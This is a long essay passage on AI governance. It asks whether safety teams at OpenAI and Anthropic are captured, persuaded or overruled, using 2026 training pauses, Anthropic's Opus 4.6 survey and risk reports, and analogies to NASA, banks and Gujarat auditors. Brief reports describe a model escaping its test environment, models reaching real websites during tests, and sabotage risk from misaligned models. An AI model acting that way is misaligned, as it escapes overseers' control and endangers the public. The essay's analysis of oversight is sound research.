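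Amodei calls a more general version of this argument the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic because of it, and the rivals copy it. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A safety researcher who accepts the argument has a sincere safety reason to want the next model soon. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

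### Iterative deployment and the burden of proof

OpenAI argues that releasing models early "aids rather than opposes safety", and its argument does not depend on what competitors do. The argument appears in its March 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*, which Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes at length. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, which people could prepare for only by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. It now expected a series of gradually better systems. The way to make the next one safe would then be to learn from how people use the current one, while society has time to adapt.

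This strategy has considerable merit, because testers inside a company can't think of everything that millions of users will try, and faults in a weak model are easy to fix. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of the post but accepts the strategy for the models of that time, provided the company uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". He also distinguishes models that run on a company's own computers, which it can switch off, from models that anyone can download, which nobody can recall.

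The argument for iterative deployment is weakest when a new model differs greatly from the last. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*) that the approach works best when releases are frequent and changes are small, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would change so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said that a gradual rollout may expose the public to a harmful capability before the company has dealt with it.

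Brundage objected to OpenAI's account of its own history. In February 2019 the company had announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version for fear of misuse. Many academics thought the fear was overblown or a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a partial version and, months later, the whole model, and no disaster followed. The 2025 post attributed this caution to the old belief in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had taken part in the decision, replied that the belief had played no role. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered exactly what the company now called iterative deployment.

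He worried about the lesson staff would draw from the post. It seemed to him to treat concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and to imply "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

For the medicines assistant, the launch decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the safety team asks 1,000 test questions, gets 2 dangerous answers, and has a limit of 1 in 1,000. With so few dangerous answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 in 1,000, so nobody can prove whether the assistant is within the limit. The launch waits if the product unit has to prove that the assistant is within the limit, but goes ahead if the safety team has to prove that it is over. A company can therefore get most of the benefit of a weaker standard by shifting the burden of proof, without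 changing the standard itself.

OpenAI did not announce any such rule in the post, and Brundage was describing an impression ("it feels as if"). Trager similarly thought the company might be preparing to justify departing from its earlier standards, and that it had not shown the new ones were better. A company should become less cautious about dangers that turn out to be small, but one harmless release is weak evidence about the next, more capable model, much as NASA's safe landings were weak evidence about its O-rings. OpenAI could not have known in February 2019 that GPT-2 would do so little harm.

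### The slowdowns of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work they could have continued. This is the best evidence that these companies sometimes choose caution despite competition. Most of this evidence concerns training, in which a model first learns from an enormous body of text (pretraining) and then practises tasks by trial and error, earning a reward when it succeeds (reinforcement learning).

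| Announced | What the company held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August (OpenAI) | Work on its unreleased Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities |
| 18 August (OpenAI) | Reinforcement learning for its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | The Hugging Face break-in and the results on Astra |
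| About 1 September (Anthropic) | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents reported in July, one in a British government test |
| 30 November (Anthropic) | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | A higher standard of security and alignment; better misuse filters |

The first of these decisions followed directly from a written rule. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines a "critical" hacking ability partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this and said only that it "cannot rule out" the possibility (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as Brundage wanted.

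The pause of 18 August was narrower than the headlines suggested. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* noted that smaller training exercises and evaluations continued. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Yicai also described commentators who suspected that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. It reported that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth compared with Anthropic's. The disappointment made any delay more damaging to OpenAI, and so a more convincing sign of sincerity, but it also gave OpenAI a stronger motive to hide any technical failure.

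A further pause may have followed. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of a report in The Verge, describes a halt to training from 20 September after another model got out of its test environment. The summaries differ in their details and are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit OpenAI's decision soon afterwards to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

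The earlier pauses all followed an incident or an alarming test result. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the first ones but hoped that companies would act "proactively" next time. Amodei described Anthropic's November delay as proactive and denied that any incident had caused it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to projects such as alignment, which is harder to fake than a delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public deception.

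Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026) reported this result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but thought it slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start in January with better methods than it had in November.

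The two men were measuring different things, and both could be right. With a six-week delay, Anthropic might lose half of a three-month lead over a competitor and still hardly change when anyone builds a dangerous system. If so, the delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead to be cautious, but it doesn't do much to show that the world has gained much time.

Anthropic's other new measure may do more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland's group estimated that if Anthropic kept this up while AI increasingly automated its own development, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found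 that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the same group's model, so their result is not independent support for the group's estimates. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the wait hopelessly short and compared it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

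### Who decided to slow down

These decisions would be strong evidence of healthy control functions if safety staff had demanded them, but the companies' explanations came from senior leaders. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly explained the August pause. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quoted the company and Altman, but no one from the safety teams. At Anthropic, Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" on a higher standard, but did not name a person or committee.

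The safety teams probably had some part in the two-week pause. OpenAI's warning about Astra came from internal assessments of the model's abilities, the kind of testing that Heidecke's former group did. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal safety advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. But it is unclear whether the safety staff asked for two weeks and got them, asked for three months and got two weeks, or learned of the pause after Altman had decided on it. In the second case, the company's leaders would have overruled the safety staff, even though the pause looks like a victory for caution.

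Much of the public pressure to slow down came from outside the control functions. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. It eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, whose own companies' models would be slowed. At NASA and Credit Suisse, the people responsible for the risky work mostly wanted it to go ahead. In AI, some of the most senior people responsible for such work asked for a way to slow it, though one that would also apply to their competitors.

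Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race. A chief executive who starts a voluntary pause can also end it. Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan in September that the pauses were a good first step but were "ad hoc decisions", and that the industry needed pacing that outsiders could predict and verify.

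## How can one tell a captured safety team from a persuaded or overruled one?

When a company releases a model, outsiders usually see only the decision, which fits any of the six outcomes in the medicines assistant example. The number of launches a safety team has stopped is a poor guide to whether it has been captured.

### Counting vetoes

Suppose an independent team blocks 10 per cent of launches and a captured team blocks 1 per cent. These rates, like the others in this calculation, are invented. An investigator at first thinks a team is equally likely to be either, then learns that it has reviewed 20 launches and blocked none. The chance of this happening is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, if the team is independent, and 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, if it is captured. The probability of capture therefore rises from 50 per cent to

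*0.82 / (0.82 + 0.12) ≈ 87 per cent*

This result depends heavily on the assumption that an independent team blocks 10 per cent of launches. An independent team that joins projects early may solve most problems before the formal review and block only 3 per cent. It would then have a 54 per cent chance of blocking none of the 20 launches, and the probability of capture would be only 60 per cent. To return to 87 per cent, the investigator would need to see more than 90 reviews without a block. At the pace of Robinson's 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, that would take about 26 years.

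A single refusal doesn't show much either. Under the original rates, a team that had blocked exactly one of 20 launches would still have a 38 per cent chance of being captured. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weak evidence about its safety teams, even if they stopped it.

The calculation also ignores overruled teams, which refuse but block nothing, so an investigator should count refusals as well as blocked launches.

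Companies more often publish the number of reviews. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses" and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines sensitive uses as those that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. These totals don't show how often reviewers refused. Microsoft has said that it declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. That suggests its reviews can end in a refusal, but the statement doesn't give a rate.

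The team's decisions on launches that missed a limit set in advance would be more useful evidence. Suppose 3 of the 20 launches missed it and the team approved all three without new evidence. If an independent team would approve such a launch 10 per cent of the time and a captured one 80 per cent, the independent team would have a 0.1 per cent chance of approving all three and the captured team a 51 per cent chance. The three decisions might be related, but an investigator would still learn much more from them than from the lack of a veto in 20 launches.

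### Six records

To find such approvals, an investigator needs records from before, during and after each review:

| Record | Possible sign of capture | Innocent explanation | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of limits and test results | The team eased a limit after seeing the result | The old limit measured the wrong thing | An auditor; the public can see the dates if the company publishes them |
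| Edits to the final assessment | The team's head removed a recommendation against release | The head corrected a mistake and the reviewers agreed | An auditor, or a board that asks for drafts |
| First and final conclusions | Reviewers moved from "no" to "yes" without new evidence | They had misread the question or found a fault in the test | An auditor or the board; the public only if the company discloses both |
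| Reasons for exceptions | The team cited a deadline or a rival, and kept renewing the exception | The exception was short and came with an extra safeguard | The board or an auditor |
| Planned and actual testing time | The team called shorter tests sufficient at launch after launch | Automation let it run the same tests faster | An auditor; the public only if the company reports both |
| What followed each escalation | Staff stopped objecting although products kept failing tests | Managers had begun to fix problems earlier | The board, if concerns reach it; otherwise an auditor |

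If a safety team was persuaded to change its conclusion, its file should contain a new test, safeguard or argument dated between the old conclusion and the new one. An overruled team's file should still contain its refusal.

A captured team could keep all these records in order. If it has learned which limits the product unit will tolerate, it can set a lenient limit before each test and apply it faithfully. The investigator would notice this only by comparing limits across several launches.

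### Five answers that changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives an unusually detailed example of first and final conclusions. It describes how the company decided whether the model could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. If the model could, Anthropic would need a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

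Anthropic had set thresholds in advance for a series of automated tests. A model that scored below them clearly lacked the ability, while one that scored above them needed closer scrutiny. Opus 4.6 scored above most of the thresholds. Anthropic decided that the tests had become too easy to be useful and relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, for which it had set no threshold.

Eleven of the 16 thought it unlikely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, with some doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company reported that all five had been judging a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection,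 and gave the final result as 0 of 16.

The evaluator METR examined this survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It learned that one of the five people Anthropic followed up with had never directly answered the question, so "0 of 16" was not accurate. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. It also criticised the answer options, because the lowest was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50 per cent. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40 per cent chance, the result would still have been 0 of 16.

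Checking only the worrying answers can distort a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 4 of 16 people think a model has crossed a threshold. One of them misreads the question and answers "no", and two of the other 12 misread it and answer "yes", so five people answer "yes". If the company checks only those five, it corrects two mistakes and counts 3, but if it checks everyone, it gets the correct count of 4.

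Anthropic doesn't seem to have gained much from switching to the survey, although the switch resembles the banks' habit of changing a measure after a breach. The company called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and prepared a sabotage risk report like the one it would have owed if the model had crossed the threshold. It also published the five original answers, which a company trying to hide pressure on its staff would probably have left out. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied heavily on its own tests and on months of public use in which the model had not automated any dangerous field of research. Nobody had those months of evidence at launch. The published record fits a team persuaded by weak evidence better than it fits a captured one.

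Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing the model and to analyse the results. It warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes that they do not fully understand. An auditor would therefore need to know who or what had changed the tests and how long the testing took.

### Disagreement in public

At Google, the reviewers' reported recommendation against releasing Bard became public only through the press, but Anthropic has published some of its reviewers' objections itself. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models might act against people's interests and contribute to a later catastrophe. They released it with a signed review by two colleagues and another by METR. Both sets of reviewers accepted that the risk was very low but questioned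 some of the evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not endorse every criticism and thought more time could have settled some of the disagreements, but they published without waiting for consensus. Because the reviews came out with the report, readers could judge the objections for themselves.

METR has also published some of its first and final conclusions. It sent Anthropic a draft of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Opus 4.6, and Anthropic then revised the risk report. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, and listed them all. Readers can check whether Anthropic added evidence, narrowed its claim or merely changed the wording in each case. In May, METR (2026) also published both versions of its review of the automated-research section.

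These reviews came too late to affect the launch, since METR began the first on 11 February, after the model's release. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of either one. It didn't, but outsiders can read only the reviews that a company allows to be published. One safeguard was that METR was free to say it was reviewing the reports, so people might have noticed if a review never appeared.

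Another disagreement became public in August 2026, when Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given one of its models access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review the draft. The review disclosed that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because recent incidents had made it less certain.

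Raising an estimate of danger from "very low" to "low" on uncertain evidence is the opposite of advocating for speed, but outsiders don't know who argued for the change. The safety staff may have persuaded or overruled other executives who wanted "very low", or the executives may have been more cautious than the people whose job was to check them.

### When the threshold moves

Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web reported that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make these weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report acknowledged that Anthropic's models may give significant help to people trying to make such weapons, but concluded that the models do not meet the new threshold. The models might have met the old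 one. Credit Suisse's switch to the "Bad Week" test similarly made Archegos look less dangerous, although its positions had not changed.

The change has a reasonable explanation, since "significantly help" is vague and the new wording describes the main obstacle to making these weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the dates of all its versions, including five between February and July 2026. Outsiders can therefore tell when a threshold changed, but the dates don't show whether the people who changed it had already seen results that would have crossed the old one.

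Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people who are rushing to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. Mowshowitz accepts that good evidence can justify loosening a rule, since otherwise nobody could risk writing a strict one, but he wants companies to demand much better evidence than they do now, especially when a decision is pending. He still thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good release decisions. A change of threshold would look more innocent if the company still applied the old one to the model under review.

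### What happens to an objection

Under Anthropic's policy, internal criticism of a risk report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who usually make the decision, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. Otherwise, they may learn of an objection only after the decision. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, but they would need the drafts to compare it with the reviewers' first conclusions.

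About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The reviewer could confirm that the company had asked for criticism without learning whether it had ignored a good objection. The trust can demand an external review of a risk report's substance, but The Next Web reported that the trust had not done so for the August report.

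The board also receives quarterly updates on staff reports that the company may have broken its policy. A quarter without any such reports is hard to interpret. In *Safety in Context* (2025), the National Academies' account of a workshop on managing AI risk, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warns that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School adds that people may keep quiet because they fear seeming incompetent or negative. A board could compare the number of objections with the number of failed tests. If products kept failing tests after the objections had stopped, someone would probably have to ask staff in private why they no longer objected.

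People outside the company may not get an answer even when they ask directly. After Anthropic's models reached real websites during tests, members of Congress asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they complained that Anthropic had not addressed these questions. If nobody was reviewing the logs, a control was missing. If a reviewer saw the activity and thought it acceptable, that could be an early sign of capture or an honest mistake. If a reviewer raised the alarm and managers carried on, the managers overruled the reviewer.

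## Which arrangements keep a control function independent?

The best evidence that working conditions can make checkers more honest comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

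### Auditors who could not lose the client

The old system had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Each audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, an audit firm had to stop auditing a factory after three consecutive years, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 or so. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings.

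The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers made four changes:

- They chose an auditor for each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

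Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to do this. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

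Incentives probably reduce deliberate falsehood more than honest bias. That would explain why these results seem to conflict with the experiments by Moore and colleagues, in which advisers favoured their own side however the researchers paid them. Those advisers sincerely misjudged an uncertain value, whereas many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their figures were false, and a second reading could expose them.

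The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got all four. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforced one another. If factories can choose their auditors, for example, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency even when somebody repeats the readings. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

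Employees are a harder case, since they have only one client, who also decides whether to promote them. A company could still copy parts of the scheme by drawing reviewers by lot from a central pool and having a second team repeat some of their tests. This would work well for the medicines assistant's rate of dangerous answers, which anyone can measure again, but less well for a judgement such as whether a determined attacker could get round a filter.

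A company that releases few models would also have to repeat tests differently, for example by repeating a fifth of the tests for every model instead of choosing at random which models to recheck. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten readings had about an 89 per cent chance that the engineers would repeat at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If an AI company releases four models a year and rechecks each with a probability of 20 per cent, there is a 41 per cent chance that it will recheck none of them that year.

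### Do banks with powerful risk officers take less risk?

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on a company's own control staff, so most of the evidence about them comes from comparing companies. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) used hand-collected data on the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. A bank scored higher if, for instance, its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was close to the chief executive's, or if the board's risk committee met often.

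Banks that scored well in 2006, before the financial crisis, had less downside risk in 2007 and 2008. In a 2012 version of the study, Ellul and Yerramilli extended the data to cover 1995 to 2010 and found that banks with higher scores had higher returns on their assets and a lower risk of extreme losses in later years.

It is hard to tell whether the risk officers caused this. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case the bank would have been safer even with a weaker officer. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and allowed for the possibility that past risk had shaped its risk function. These methods deal with lasting differences between banks, but not with a board that becomes more cautious and both strengthens the risk officer and cuts dangerous lending at the same time. The index also measures a risk officer's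 standing more than her willingness to refuse deals. She may earn a high salary because she is good at stopping bad deals, or because the dealmakers find her helpful.

Later research is mixed. In 2012 Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid reported that banks whose chief risk officer answered to the board rather than the chief executive performed better during the crisis. But in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that large American banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, risky kinds of derivatives. They suggested that the officers came in aiming to maximise shareholder returns, and that other managers watched their own risks less carefully once someone else was responsible for them.

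If this finding is right, appointing a control function can make a company less safe even if nobody captures it afterwards. But a bank might have appointed a risk officer because it already planned to expand into derivatives, so here too the appointment may not have caused the expansion. The studies also measured different things, and powerful risk officers may restrain a bank while weak ones mostly reassure it.

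### Pay, dismissal and the way to the board

Companies and their regulators use several arrangements to protect control staff, and each leaves a gap:

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the board | A manager softens or withholds an objection | Directors lack the time or knowledge to judge it |
| Board approval for pay and dismissal | An executive punishes the head of the function | Junior staff remain exposed, and the head may want a later job in the business |
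| A separate budget | The business cuts the staff who check it | Senior executives can still cut the budget |
| A waiting period between sales and oversight | A new head has to judge deals or clients of their own | Fewer candidates know the products well |
| Independent repetition of some tests | A false or careless result goes unnoticed | Some judgements can't be repeated like a measurement |

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, recommended several of these protections in 2015. It said the board should approve a chief risk officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. A bank that removed the officer should announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The officer should have no responsibility for any part of the bank that earns revenue.

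Such rules would have made it harder for the chief executive of HBOS to replace a risk manager with someone from sales. They would have helped less at Credit Suisse, where the marketing man who took over the monitoring of Archegos ranked well below the chief risk officer. To protect its control function, a company has to consider the people who handle individual clients or models as well as the head of the function.

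### NASA's independent technical authority

After the loss of Columbia, investigators recommended that NASA separate the power to waive technical requirements from responsibility for the schedule and budget. An independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, would set the standards, decide which faults counted as abnormal, and have the sole power to grant waivers. Under this system, Mulloy could not have both imposed and waived the launch constraint on Challenger's boosters, as he did.

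NASA began carrying out the plan in 2004 and reorganised it in 2006, giving the authority to engineers and safety staff at the space centres. These staff had their own line of appeal to headquarters, and their funding was separate from that of the programmes they checked. They were closer to the work than a single central body would have been, but they again belonged to centres that wanted their projects to succeed.

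In June 2006, soon after the new system began, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but did not appeal, because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

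The technical authority did not stop the launch, and the safe return is only weak evidence that Griffin was right. But he knew that his two most senior checkers objected and why, and he had to take responsibility for disagreeing with them. In contrast, nobody asked the safety staff for their views before Challenger's last launch.

### Independence costs knowledge

A separate team usually learns less about a product than a team that works beside its designers. Suppose a model has 100 faults. A reviewer embedded in the product unit finds 80 but reports only 60 per cent of them, because he doesn't want to annoy his colleagues. A separate reviewer finds 50 and reports 96 per cent of them. Both report 48 faults, so a company that counted only the reports would think the two arrangements worked equally well.

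The separate reviewer needs better access, while the embedded one needs protection or someone else to report what he knows. If the company requires the embedded reviewer to log every fault as he finds it, and a separate team reads the log, that team can report 96 per cent of the 80 faults he finds, or about 77. He has to log them before any discussion of the launch date. If he enters only the faults he would have reported anyway, the separate team will learn little that is new. For automated tests, the computer can save every result without anyone's involvement.

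### Who can stop a release at OpenAI or Anthropic?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the formal power to require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI set out this power in October 2025 in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its corporate restructuring. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. The other members initially sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company, which made them partly responsible for the business they were checking.

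Directors who meet occasionally depend on what staff tell them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, the committee kept its powers but lost a source of evidence.

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it attributed the decision to concerns its researchers had raised. Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). That is a good sign for the staff below the committee, but it doesn't show whether the committee had to use its power or whether executives agreed with the researchers before the committee was needed.

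At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent to a bank's chief risk officer. The October 2024 version of the company's policy made this officer responsible for approving training and release decisions, making sure the policy had enough resources, handling staff reports of violations, interpreting the policy in doubtful cases and proposing changes to it. One person could therefore apply the standard, interpret it and propose a new one. When the company relaxed the policy in February 2026, Kaplan held the post and was also chief science officer. The Basel Committee's rules would not allow a bank to combine jobs this way. But Kaplan understood the models and, as a co-founder, would have been hard to intimidate.

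Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more removed from the business. It elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October 2026 and that the chief executive, Amodei, breaks ties. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, so Amodei's side could have won a vote that split along those lines.

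Outsiders can't easily judge how strong Anthropic's trust is, because its governing agreement is not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explained that the company's plans for selling shares to the public would give its seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) said that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which he thought looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs has become a trustee, but Kahn, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026), expected the share sale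 to put the whole structure under growing pressure.

All of these bodies need someone to tell them whether the information they receive is accurate. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that internal auditors could do this. They would be independent of senior managers and report to the board. They would check whether the company's risk management was effective and whether the board had an accurate picture of the danger, without repeating the safety team's work. Staff could also bring concerns to them.

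For the medicines assistant, such an auditor might find that the safety team had cut its test from 1,000 questions to 250 and that nobody had told the directors. Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that it works only if auditors can recognise bad practices, and that senior managers can capture it too.

### What the law protects

Legal protection could help staff whose concerns are ignored within their company. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the public. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it largely protects control staff. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and inform directors about the reports every quarter.

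The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate. It does not list private evaluators such as METR. OpenAI dismissed Korbak after a dispute about his contact with METR. He might therefore have had stronger protection if he had taken the same information to the attorney general, although METR was better placed to understand it.

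Even well-drafted whistleblower laws do little once a team has been captured, because they help people who still think something is wrong, and the team's members no longer see anything to report. The laws may still slow capture, because strict staff who feel safe are more likely to stay and object.

Two other American states have similar protections, and a federal proposal would extend them nationally, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The proposal, a House draft released in June 2026, would also require third-party audits, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to that month and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had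 become law. Such a law makes it harder for a company to abandon its current standard but does little to correct a standard that was already too low.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the models' sale. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

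Under a voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, companies are also asked to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and auditing serious risks, much like the three lines. The code's signs of a healthy culture include enough independence for the staff who assess risk, and anonymous surveys of whether employees feel able to raise concerns. Few other official documents on AI address the conditions in which capture develops. However, a company could meet most of these requirements on paper, and the Commission would need to interview staff to find out whether they felt independent.

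### Who chooses the evaluator?

AI companies' safety claims still rest entirely on their own tests or on outside evaluators they chose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The paper proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and provide funding, which would resemble Gujarat's central pool. In September, the campaign group ARI (2026) joined other organisations in asking the US Senate to make audits compulsory and independent.

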